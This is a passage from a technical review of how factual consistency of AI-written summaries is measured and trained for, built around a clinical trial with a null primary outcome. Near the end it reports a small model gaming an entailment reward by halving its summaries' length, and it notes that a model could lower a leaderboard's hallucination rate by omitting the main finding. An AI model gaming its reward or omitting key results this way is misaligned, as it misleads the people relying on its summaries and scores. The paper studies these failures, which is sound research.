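Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, assumed that a summary and its source should give similar answers to the same questions. One model writes questions from the summary, another answers them from the source, and the score is how closely those answers match the summary's. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, reports that the software chooses the expected answers from names and key phrases in the summary. Fabbri, Wu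 and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, improved the parts of this process and outperformed earlier question answering scores by 14% on average. They also found that combining their score with an entailment score worked better than using either alone.

For the fatigue-only summary, the software might generate the question "What was significantly lower with the new drug?" The answer from both the source and the summary would be "fatigue", so the summary would score well. The score for the "no difference" summary depends on whether the software generates a question about the difference and, if so, whether it treats "none" and "not statistically significant" as the same answer.

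Questions written from the source can reveal omissions. *QuestEval* (2021) uses questions from both the source and the summary, and allows "unanswerable" as an answer. A question about how many patients relapsed would have no answer in the fatigue-only summary. But every summary leaves many questions about its source unanswered, so this only helps if the question about relapse counts for more than one about, say, the number of hospitals.

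### Scores that count small claims

A sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore split a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated the share that a chosen source supports. For a text y with a set of claims A, and a source C, the score is

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every claim a in A,

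where |A| is the number of claims and the bracket counts 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if not. A model's FActScore is the average over all the texts it writes, leaving out requests it declines.

Min and colleagues checked AI-written biographies against Wikipedia. Human raters found that Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies and 71.5% of those in biographies by PerplexityAI, which could search the web. An automatic version, in which language models split the text into claims and check each one, came within 2 points of the human scores. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, uses the same two steps.

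The three summaries are short enough to score by hand. The faithful one makes five claims: the number of patients, the two relapse rates, the lack of statistical significance, and the trial being too small to show which drug is better. The first four are in the source. The fifth follows from the confidence interval but isn't stated in the results section, so a strict checker would reject it. The "no difference" summary makes three claims, and a strict checker would reject the one about relapses. The fatigue-only summary makes two claims, and both are in the source.

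| Summary | Strict checker | Lenient checker | Primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | reported |
| "No difference" | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | reported too strongly |
| Fatigue only | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | missing |

A strict checker scores the fatigue-only summary highest and marks the faithful summary down for the sentence that a reader most needs. A lenient checker gives all three summaries the same score.

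Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore measures precision, the share of a text's claims that are right, and not recall, the share of the important facts that the text includes. It also gives every claim the same weight, so ten correct details about the hospitals and the patients' ages would raise the "no difference" summary from 67% to 92% with a strict checker, without improving its claim about relapses. Min and colleagues also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Both assumptions are reasonable for biographies but often fail for a paper that reports a null result in a table and calls it promising in the discussion.

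### Grading by a language model

Many developers now give a large language model the source and the response and ask it whether the response is faithful. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used test of this kind. It has 1,719 requests, some of them for summaries, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Each "judge" model marks a response as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The score is the share of responses marked accurate, averaged over the judges.

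Later that year, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests but replaced the judges. Both teams compared their judges with human ratings. The table shows the errors of the judges they chose. The figures for the two newer judges are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Unsupported responses it passed | Supported responses it failed |
|---|---|---|
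| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (second version) | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (second version) | 32% | 27% |

Each version had its own set of human ratings, so the rows for old and new judges aren't directly comparable. Cheng and colleagues found that the old judges did worse overall than the new ones on the new set. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 responses that people had found unsupported.

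Errors this large limit what a high score can mean. If the error rates were the same for every model, a model whose responses were all fully supported would score about 78%, and one with no fully supported responses would score about 42%. The rates must differ somewhat between models, because o3, an OpenAI model, scored 36.2%, below that minimum. Part of its low score may come from a separate rule that counts evasive or very vague responses as inaccurate. That rule discourages empty answers, but the fatigue-only summary is specific and on topic, so a judge could well accept it.

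The requests are also a poor test of how models summarise null results, because Jacovi and colleagues left out tasks that needed expert knowledge, mathematical reasoning or an analysis of tone. One of the public requests is about a study of pregnancy in women over 40, but a model could do well on the whole test without being able to interpret a confidence interval.

### What current models score

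In December 2025, the scores on the second version of FACTS Grounding were as follows, with margins of error of 2 to 3 points.

| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the leaderboard with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. The leaderboard still accepts new models, so others may have passed GPT-5.2 since.

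These scores are lower than those from the first version, but the judges and their instructions changed between versions, so the drop is little evidence about the models themselves. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) lists Gemini 2.0 Flash as an early leader on the first version, with 83.6%. The choice of judges may also affect the ranking, since language models tend to favour their own outputs. Cheng and colleagues use two judges to reduce this bias, but one is from Google and the other from OpenAI, and models from those companies have the four highest scores in the table. Sharing a developer with a judge does not guarantee a high score, however, since GPT-5.1 scored low.

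Vectara, a company that sells a model for detecting unsupported statements, runs another leaderboard. Models summarise more than 7,700 articles, including medical and scientific ones, in at most a fifth of the original length. Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, meaning the summary contains something the source does not support. When Vectara launched the current version of the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%, and the rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. GPT-5 had come third on FACTS Grounding, so a model's rank depends a good deal on the test.

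Vectara reports how often a model declines to summarise and how long its summaries are, but not whether they include the main finding. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by reporting only details it is unlikely to get wrong. Vectara also prompts models to "maintain the tone of the passage", which amounts to telling them to keep the spin when an abstract contains it.

The detector is a weak point too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, which researchers at Vectara developed because of the limits of existing detectors. Before grading a summary, the judge model reads other summaries of the same source in which people have marked the errors. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), its grades match human labels much better than those of specially trained detectors or a judge without examples. This approach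 might suit null results, since the examples could include a summary with "no difference" marked as an error, but people first have to annotate several summaries of every source.

### Scoring the primary outcome separately

A general penalty for omissions would not solve the problem of the fatigue-only summary, because every summary has to omit most of its source. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a model trained to measure the similarity of two texts by how completely they share the same facts. On 1,600 news summaries, the correlation between the model's scores and expert ratings of consistency fell from 0.21 before this training to 0.02 after it, probably because the model penalised faithful summaries for being short.

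A better approach is to decide which facts a summary must contain, then check for them. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, separates these two steps. One part estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of the record, based on clinicians' past summaries. The other scores whether the new summary states the sentence's content directly (2), reflects it indirectly (1) or leaves it out (0).

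For a clinical trial, the first step is easier, because the investigators named the primary outcome in advance. Learning which results matter from published abstracts would also be risky, because abstracts of null trials often contain spin, and a model might learn that null primary outcomes can be left out.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) checks whether a summary includes a chosen fact without searching the summary for it. It changes the fact in the source and measures how much the probability a language model assigns to the same summary falls. For example, if the relapse counts in the source were changed from 40 and 48 to 10 and 48, a faithful summary of the relapse result should become much less probable. The probability of a summary that reports only fatigue should hardly change, which indicates that it omitted the relapse result. The method distinguished omissions with four open-weight models,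 though the results also depended on how the source was worded.

The same idea might help catch summaries that claim "no difference" when the result is inconclusive, though nobody appears to have tried it. Someone could narrow the interval in the source from 0.58–1.21 to 0.97–1.03, which would turn an inconclusive result into evidence of no important effect. A summary that conveys the uncertainty should then become less probable, while one that claims "no difference" should not.

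The coverage and faithfulness scores should not simply be averaged. The fatigue-only summary would get 100% for faithfulness and 0% for coverage, and the 50% average would make it look mediocre when it leaves out the trial's main result. Cheng and colleagues use a better rule in another test, which asks questions about images. People list the essential facts for each question, and a response is accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage check on 67.7% of questions and the contradiction check on 58.8%, but passed both on only 46.9%. For the example trial, the essential facts would be that the primary outcome was relapse, that the difference was not statistically significant, and that the data are compatible with an important benefit or harm.

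### How well automatic scores agree with experts

In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested automatic scores on summaries of trials. They had GPT-4, Llama-2-Chat and Alpaca (an early open model) each rewrite 115 trial abstracts in plain language, producing 345 summaries. Two fifth-year medical students rated how well each summary described the patients, treatment, comparison treatment and outcomes, and separately rated each reported result.

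The ratings ran from 4 (accurate) to 1 (missing), so a missing result was rated lower than an inaccurate one, which received 2. That order is debatable for null results, because a false claim that a drug works may do more harm than leaving the result out.

Alpaca had the highest average rating, 3.53, compared with 3.33 for GPT-4 and 3.00 for Llama-2. Alpaca mostly copied from the abstracts, and its summaries were no easier to read than the originals. GPT-4 and Llama-2 simplified much more, but 31% of GPT-4's summaries and 38% of Llama-2's contained at least one false addition, compared with 7% of Alpaca's.

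One of these additions turned a study's aim into a finding. The researchers wanted to find out whether raloxifene, a drug for bone loss, prevents the effects of diabetes on the bones of rats. Llama-2 wrote that the drug "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones". Summaries of null trials can contain the same error, because the trials' abstracts usually state the hoped-for benefit as the aim. A checker that looks for similar wording may accept that sentence as support for a claim that the treatment works.

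In another example, GPT-4 summarised a trial of personalised nutrition advice as finding "no difference" in folate intake between people with and without a risk gene, and concluded that knowing about the gene didn't make people eat healthier. Joseph and colleagues criticise the summary for leaving out the comparison group, which received general advice on healthy eating. They do not discuss whether "no difference" was justified.

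The table shows how closely several automatic scores followed the experts' ratings of individual summaries.

| Automatic score | Correlation with average rating | Correlation with rating of reported results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, after first extracting the trial's key elements | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, reading the full texts | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| QAFactEval | 0.41 | 0.34 |
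| AlignScore | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B, a small language model | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The scores did better at comparing the three summarising models. Most ranked Alpaca first, as the experts had, but this is weak evidence with only three models to rank. For someone checking a single summary, the correlations in the table matter more, and even the best leave a lot of room for error. When GPT-4 was given the full texts, it often rated summaries highly that the experts had rated low. QuestEval tended to give low scores to summaries that the experts had rated highly, which is safer for screening but creates more work.

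Later methods use different checkers but check for much the same things. MiniCheck made small checkers more accurate, FACTS Grounding uses newer language models as judges, and FaithJudge gives its judge examples. These changes address the weak correlations of the older scores, but they don't give the primary outcome extra weight. FactPICO's ratings would be a good test of the 2026 judges, especially if someone added a separate rating for how each summary handles null results.

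### Agreement between human raters

Automatic scores are usually judged against human ratings, so disagreement between raters limits what the comparison can show. Agreement is high when the facts are simple, as in Min and colleagues' biographies, where two raters gave the same label to 88% to 96% of the claims. In the news datasets that Laban and colleagues collected, agreement measured by kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.80, and earlier research had found that reaching high agreement can take as many as eight raters.

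In FactPICO, the raters agreed well on the treatment (kappa 0.80) and the comparison treatment (0.73), but only moderately on whether a summary reported the results accurately (0.47). With four possible ratings and the version of kappa that FactPICO uses, 0.47 means that the two raters chose the same rating about 60% of the time. A correlation of about 0.5 between GPT-4 and these ratings may therefore partly reflect the raters' inconsistency.

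The raters discussed 60 summaries together to settle how to rate the descriptions of the trials, but they rated the results without any discussion, so their low agreement on the results doesn't prove that results are harder to judge. Written rules for common problem phrases, such as whether "no difference" can stand for "no significant difference", would probably have raised agreement.

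## Tests and detectors built for overstatement

A claim can have some support in its source and still overstate the evidence. Researchers have built tools that rate how strong a claim is, compare its strength with the evidence, or look for particular kinds of spin. They did not design these tools to distinguish inconclusive results from evidence of no important effect, but a test that does so could reuse parts of them.

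### Early models of certainty and exaggeration

Software for finding uncertainty in scientific writing has often counted hedges, such as "may" and "suggests". *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) found that hedges explain only part of how certain a sentence sounds. Annotators rated findings from news stories and abstracts on a six-point scale, and the correlation between their ratings and the number of hedges was 0.55. The sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no hedges but clearly expresses doubt.

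The annotators also recorded which aspect of a finding was uncertain. Doubt about whether something happens was associated with a much lower overall rating, while doubt about a number or the extent of a change made little difference. A confidence interval mostly expresses doubt about extent, so readers may overlook the uncertainty unless the summary also states it in words.

A language model trained on these ratings predicted them with a correlation of 0.63. However, it scores only the wording, so "The new drug does not reduce relapses" gets the same score whether the trial had 400 patients or 12,000.

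*Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) compares the main claim of a press release with that of the study's abstract. Experts had already rated the strength of both claims, and the paper uses a four-level scale: no relationship, correlation, possible cause and definite cause. A press release exaggerates if its claim is higher on the scale than the abstract's, and downplays if it is lower. The press release exaggerated in 144 of 663 pairs and downplayed in 113.

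This scale does not suit null results, because its lowest level is "no relationship". If an abstract reports no significant difference in relapses and a summary claims that the drug has no effect, both fall at that level and the pair counts as "same". The labels can also mislead when the result concerns harms. A summary that replaces "may cause heart attacks" with "does not cause heart attacks" would count as downplaying, although it makes the drug look better.

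Wright and Augenstein measured performance with the F1 score, which most of the detectors below also use. It combines precision, the share of a model's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. Wright and Augenstein averaged it over the three labels. A model that always answered "same" would be right for 61% of the pairs, but its average F1 would be only about 0.25. Their best model, which rated the strength of each claim separately and then compared the ratings, reached an average F1 of 0.61.

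### Scoring a claim against the rest of the paper

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, went further by comparing claims with the evidence behind them. They collected 872 machine-learning papers whose peer reviewers had all given the same overall score, and looked for claims in the abstract and introduction that went beyond what the rest of the paper supports. Eight language models did the labelling:

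1. They read each sentence of the abstract and introduction and voted on whether it stated one of the paper's own contributions or findings. This produced 10,641 claims.
2. For each claim, they selected the supporting sentences from the body of the paper. The five models that can process images also selected tables and figures.
3. Each model scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once from the paper's evidence alone and once more with each peer review. For the test papers, the final label is the average of all these scores.

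James and colleagues then trained other models to find the evidence and predict the scores. After training, the best retrieval model's top 20 passages contained 48% of the supporting evidence, up from 41%. They evaluated the predicted scores with a measure of agreement that is 1 when predictions and labels are identical and falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low. The best untrained models, including GPT-5-mini, reached 0.49. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved from 0.32 to 0.53 after training on text, and to 0.58 when it also had the tables and figures.

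A small model can therefore learn to imitate the panel that labelled the claims, but there is less evidence that the panel's labels were right. Two evaluators with PhD-level expertise rated 30 claims each, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Adding the peer reviews changed the scores by only 0.03 on average. It usually raised low scores and lowered high ones, which James and colleagues interpret as better calibration. But extreme scores are partly due to chance, so a second rating would tend to be less extreme even if the reviews contained nothing useful.

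The second step is a weakness for null results because the models searched only for evidence that supports a claim. In the example trial, the fatigue score supports the claim that the new drug benefits patients, but the relapse result does not. A system that retrieves only the fatigue score is unlikely to mark the claim as overstated. Singha Roy and colleagues reduce this risk by having a separate agent search for evidence against each claim.

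The scale also does not measure understatement. A summary that described a clear benefit as uncertain would score close to 0, the best possible result.

In a case study, James and colleagues reworded a claim about how a model's numerical representations of sentences shift during training, while keeping the evidence fixed. A version beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1, and one beginning "we formally prove" scored 0.85. The case study covers only one paper, and "formally prove" changes the kind of evidence claimed as well as the tone, but the method is useful. For null results, a tester could instead change the evidence and check whether the wording of a model's summary changes with it.

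### Comparing a trial's conclusion with its abstract

Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, looked for spin by giving a model different amounts of the same abstract and asking it whether the cancer trial was positive, meaning that it met its primary outcome, or negative. If the model answered "positive" from the conclusion alone but "negative" from the full abstract, the conclusion might contain spin.

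The sample was 250 trials published in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023. Each compared two groups of patients on a single primary outcome. Two annotators classified 146 trials as positive and 104 as negative, and initially disagreed on only seven. The table shows the accuracy of three OpenAI models, all since replaced.

| Text given to the model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
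| Conclusion only | 87% | 87% | 92% |
| Methods and conclusion | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Methods, results and conclusion | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Title and full abstract | 90% | 93% | 97% |

The F1 scores were similar, from 0.89 to 0.93 with the conclusion only and from 0.91 to 0.97 with the full abstract. These scores measure how well the models recognised positive trials, not how well they detected spin.

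With o1, ten trials looked positive from the conclusion but negative from the full abstract. One of the researchers read them to find out why:

- Six conclusions did not mention the primary outcome.
- One reported an improvement in the primary outcome, but only for a subgroup of patients.
- One reported an unimproved primary outcome and better secondary outcomes without identifying which was which.
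- Two stated clearly which treatment did better, but it was the comparison treatment. The model probably mistook it for the one under test.

The last two are errors by the model rather than spin. For comparison, the researchers examined ten randomly chosen negative trials that o1 had classified correctly from the conclusion. Seven of these conclusions made the null result clear, and only one left out the primary result for the whole group.

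A mismatch is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a conclusion, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the conclusion has no spin. The method flagged eight suspicious conclusions among 104 negative trials, whereas earlier audits found spin in more than half of the abstracts of trials with null primary outcomes. Nobody checked all 104 for spin, so the number missed is unknown, but it is probably large. A conclusion that briefly mentions the null result and then focuses on a secondary outcome would usually pass, because the model can still classify the trial as negative.

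The method would also miss an unsupported claim of equivalence. If the example trial's investigators concluded that the two drugs were equally effective, a model would correctly answer "negative" both times, since the new drug had not proved better. With only two possible answers, the method can't show whether the authors treated an inconclusive result as evidence of no important effect.

Better models could make the method less sensitive. A model that has learned to associate a missing primary outcome with a negative result may correctly classify the trial as negative from its conclusion, and the mismatch would disappear although the spin remained. The same would happen if the model had memorised the trial from its training data. Koechli and colleagues argue that memorisation is less of a problem for mismatches than for overall accuracy, but it could still hide some mismatches.

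### Matching planned outcomes with reported ones

Six of the ten mismatches came from leaving out the primary outcome. Software can also look for this omission directly. *DeSpin* (Koroleva, Kamath and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that checks trial abstracts for it and two other kinds of spin.

To find a missing primary outcome, DeSpin uses the trial's registration number to look up its entry in a public registry. It extracts the primary outcome from both the registry and the article, along with the outcomes whose results the abstract reports. A language model then matches the outcomes that refer to the same thing. If none of the reported outcomes matches the primary one, DeSpin flags a possible omission. Otherwise, it checks whether the abstract reports another outcome first, or puts the primary result in a clause beginning with a word such as "although".

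DeSpin also flags statements that two treatments had similar results, unless the text shows that the investigators designed the trial to test equivalence or non-inferiority. In one such case, the authors called the results "similar" when cancer patients went a median of 10.3 months without progression on one treatment and 9.3 months on the other (p = 0.78). The same rule should catch a claim that the new drug in the example trial works as well as the standard one.

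But the rule depends on the trial's design, not on its confidence interval. It would miss false claims of non-inferiority in trials designed to test for it, such as the eleven HIV trials that Hernandez and colleagues found. It would also flag a claim of similarity after a very large trial designed to show a benefit, even if the interval excluded every important difference.

The third kind of spin is focusing on changes within each group, such as "both groups improved", which don't show whether one treatment is better than the other. The table shows F1 for the main steps.

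| Step | F1 |
|---|---|
| Finding the primary outcome | 0.88 |
| Finding the outcomes with reported results | 0.79 |
| Matching planned and reported outcomes | 0.90 |
| Finding claims of similarity | 0.86 |
| Finding comparisons within a group | 0.80 |
| Linking an outcome to its significance level | 0.94 |

Koroleva and colleagues tested these steps separately, but errors accumulate when one step depends on another. Recall was 0.90 for finding the primary outcome, 0.78 for finding the reported outcomes and 0.91 for matching them. If the errors were independent, all three steps would succeed about 64% of the time. Though rough, this figure supports the developers' decision to present DeSpin as an aid for authors and reviewers, who make the final judgement.

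In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) tested whether small, openly available language models could do the matching step without the extra training that DeSpin's model had needed. The task requires medical knowledge. For example, "glycaemic control" matches "log HbA1c", a blood sugar measurement, because it is the broader term, but "systolic BP" does not match "blood pressure" because it covers only part of the planned outcome.

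The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each model whether two outcomes matched, then compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as its first word to get a score between 0 and 1. They used 100 labelled pairs to choose the threshold for each model that best balanced finding matches and rejecting non-matches. Three models then voted on each pair.

On 2,496 test pairs, the vote reached an F1 of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.90. The accuracy overstates its performance because only 21% of the pairs were matches, so a program that always answered "no match" would have an accuracy of 0.79. The published precision (0.76) and recall (0.79) imply that the vote found about 424 of 534 matches and wrongly accepted about 135 other pairs. When detecting spin, wrongly accepting a pair is a more serious error than missing a match, because it can make an unreported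 primary outcome look reported.

Koroleva and colleagues had reached an F1 of 0.87 to 0.90 on this task by training versions of BERT, an older kind of language model, on labelled pairs. The comparison is not quite fair, because their data still contained duplicates, and a model can get a pair right from memory if it appears in both the training and test data. Ajdovec and colleagues removed about 250 duplicates from the 3,043 pairs and used only 300 pairs for development. The BERT models may well be better, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

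One common error was to accept a reported outcome that covered only part of the planned one. Ajdovec and colleagues added an instruction that the reported outcome must include every component of the planned one. F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for OLMo but fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Llama 3, which became so strict that it found only a third of the matches. Each combination of prompt and model therefore needs its own test.

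The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers. More than half of the explanations were useful, but about one in ten contained invented content. The models wrote the explanations after giving their classifications, so even a sensible explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### An illustrative test for null results

The test below combines these parts as an illustration, and nobody appears to have run it. It uses short, invented reports of the example trial that differ only in the confidence interval for relapse. Each report names relapse as the primary outcome and states that a relative change of less than 15% would not matter. The reports omit the number of patients, the event counts and the p-value because these would have to change with the interval.

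| Pair | Risk ratio for relapse | 95% interval | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.70 to 1.37 | Inconclusive |
| A | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.07 | No important difference |
| B | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.21 | Inconclusive |
| B | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.90 | Fewer relapses on the new drug |

All four reports also contain the better fatigue score and the same result for serious adverse events, a risk ratio of 2.0 with an interval of 0.51 to 7.89. A model summarises each report in a separate conversation, so that it can't compare them. A grader then checks four things:

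- The summary reports the result for relapse and does not present fatigue as the main finding.
- It gives the interval, or explains in words which effects remain possible.
- It claims that the drugs are equivalent, or that there is "no difference", only for the report with the interval of 0.90 to 1.07.
- It does not call the new drug safe or well tolerated, since none of the reports supports this.

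The summary loses a point for each failure. It also loses a point if it understates a clear finding, such as by calling the last report inconclusive. Without this penalty, a model could score well by describing every result as uncertain. The penalty should apply only when a summary leaves open a question that the interval has settled, not when it adds ordinary caution, such as a reminder that this was a single trial.

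Overstatements and understatements need separate counts. The two kinds of error would cancel out if a test subtracted one count from the other, as Peters and Chin-Yee's overgeneralisation score does with broadened and narrowed summaries. A model should pass a pair only if both summaries are right. A model that called every result inconclusive would be right about two of the four reports, and one that always reported no important difference would be right about one, but neither model would pass a pair.

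A real test would need many more pairs, covering different diseases, outcomes and thresholds. With 100 independent pairs and a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. The tester should also run a second version in which every report ends with the same spun conclusion, such as a "trend towards fewer relapses". A model might interpret the intervals correctly in plain reports but follow the authors' wording when it conflicts with the intervals.

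### Judges that respond to wording

Grading hundreds of summaries by hand is slow, so most developers would use a language model as the judge. But the wording it assesses can mislead it. The models in Yun and colleagues' experiment detected spin with an average accuracy of only 0.67, and even the best detector rated treatments higher when the abstract contained spin.

Words that express certainty or doubt can also change a judge's verdict. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found this in all five models it tested, which had to choose the better of two answers. The judges tended to prefer neutral wording to emphatic wording, and more capable judges were less affected. In a test of null results, this preference could hide understatement, because a judge might favour a vague summary of a clear benefit over a direct one. Spin would push the judge's ratings the other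 way, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

The illustrative test reduces the problem because simple arithmetic on the interval gives the right conclusion in advance. The judge only has to identify which claims the summary makes, which it can do without seeing the report. RIGOURATE and Singha Roy and colleagues' method instead require the judge to decide whether the evidence supports a claim. If the judge were asked to copy out the sentence it based each answer on, a person could check its work quickly.

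Emphasis would still be difficult to check. A judge using the checklist might pass a summary that mentions the inconclusive relapse result and then devotes three sentences to fatigue. An overall question, such as whether a reader would expect the new drug to help, might catch this, but it would again let spin sway the judge. Before using a judge, the tester could give it pairs of handwritten summaries that contain the same facts but differ in order and emphasis, and compare its ratings with those of human readers. If the judge's ratings change much more within a pair than the readers' do, people should grade the emphasis themselves.

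## Training models to stay within the source

Developers can also use faithfulness scores to train models. Most published experiments on this use news articles, Reddit posts or factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries of clinical trials. But anyone training a model to summarise null results would probably start from these methods, and their side effects could carry over.

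### Removing unsupported examples

A summarisation model learns from source texts paired with reference summaries. If the references contain claims that their sources do not support, the model learns to add such claims. XSum, a dataset of about 200,000 BBC news articles, has this flaw. Each summary is the article's opening sentence, which often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article.

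The simplest remedy is to remove training examples whose summaries the source doesn't support. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used this as a baseline in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on only the 60% of XSum examples in which an entailment model classified the summary as supported by the article. The same entailment model classified 75% of T5's summaries as supported, up from 64% without the filter. Human raters found 31.3% of them fully supported, compared with 27.3% without the filter. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the human result is inconclusive.

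Raters found only 23.6% of a sample of XSum's reference summaries fully supported, so the filter probably let through many examples with unsupported claims.

Filtering can also make summaries worse in other ways. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) tested a model that other researchers had trained only on XSum examples without detected errors. The model scored lower than an ordinary model on QuestEval (32.3 against 33.1), and its summaries shared much less wording with the reference summaries.

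An entailment filter would not remove spin from a set of trial summaries. For instance, it would keep the fatigue-only summary of the example trial.

### Contrasting correct and corrupted summaries

Contrastive training uses bad examples as well as good ones. Cao and Wang trained two summarisers, BART and PEGASUS, on correct and corrupted summaries. They made some of the corrupted ones by replacing a name with another from the article, or by having a model rewrite part of the summary. Others were the summariser's own outputs in which it had given a low probability to a name or number. Cao and Wang made a second correct version by translating the reference summary into German and back.

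The model represents each summary as a list of numbers, h. For two correct summaries i and j, the contrastive loss, which training tries to reduce, is

−log [ exp(s(hᵢ, hⱼ)) ÷ Σₖ exp(s(hᵢ, hₖ)) ],

where s measures the similarity of two representations and k runs over every other summary of the article, correct or corrupted. The loss falls as the correct summaries move closer together and the corrupted ones move away. Cao and Wang added it to the usual loss, which trains the model to predict the reference summary word by word.

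BART's QuestEval score on XSum barely changed, from 33.1 to 33.4. Human judges compared the two models' summaries of 100 articles and rated the contrastive model's summary as more factual than the ordinary model's in 31% of cases and less factual in 7%. They rated it as more informative in 9% and less informative in 13%. On CNN/Daily Mail, a second news dataset, the contrastive model did better on both factuality and informativeness.

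None of these corruptions is designed to change how strong a claim is. For null results, someone could add corrupted summaries that replace "no significant difference" with "no difference", or "too few events to compare safety" with "safe".

### Rewarding entailment

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own summaries, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes summaries with high rewards more likely. Roit and colleagues used the entailment model as the scorer. Over a whole summary, their reward is

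R(y) = (1 − α) log P(x entails y) + α log [ π₀(y | x) ÷ π(y | x) ].

Here x is the article, y is the summary, and P(x entails y) is the entailment model's probability that the article supports the summary. The model in training generates y from x with probability π(y | x), and the starting model does so with probability π₀(y | x). The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

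The second term penalises the model in training for drifting from the starting model. It is negative whenever the model in training gives a summary a higher probability than the starting model did. Without this penalty, the model could lose its ability to summarise and produce whatever text the entailment model accepts.

| Training | Accepted by the entailment model | Fully supported (human raters) | Covers the main points (human raters) | Length in tokens |
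|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 27% | 62% | 21.7 |
| Filtered data | 75% | 31% | 61% | 20.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83% | 39% | 71% | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 95% | 57% | 78% | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, the share of fully supported summaries doubled, and raters judged that more summaries covered the main points. This is strong evidence that the reward worked, although the gap between 95% and 57% shows how much the entailment model missed. Raters found 39 of 100 summaries from this version unsupported, 28 of them because of a small addition such as a name or job title. The entailment model had accepted most of those 28. The two rewarded versions also used different temperatures, so α may not explain all of the difference.

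The model improved partly by leaving out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training, nearly always for the better. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. Dropping a detail usually makes a claim safer, but shortening "no significant difference" to "no difference" overstates the result. If the entailment model accepts the shorter phrase, this reward will encourage the error.

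The smallest model they tested, with 220 million parameters, exploited the scorer more directly by shortening its summaries to about half the length of the references.

### Learning from ranked pairs

*Direct preference optimisation* needs neither a separate reward model nor new outputs during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, which learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for a pair is

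L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y₊ | x) ÷ π₀(y₊ | x)) − log (π(y₋ | x) ÷ π₀(y₋ | x)) ] ),

where x is the request, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. As before, π and π₀ are the probabilities from the model in training and the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Before training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

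In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used software to score the texts in each pair against Wikipedia and preferred the one with the higher FActScore. They trained two Llama models with 7 billion parameters on pairs drawn from several biographies of each of 296 people and several answers to questions about 150 medical conditions.

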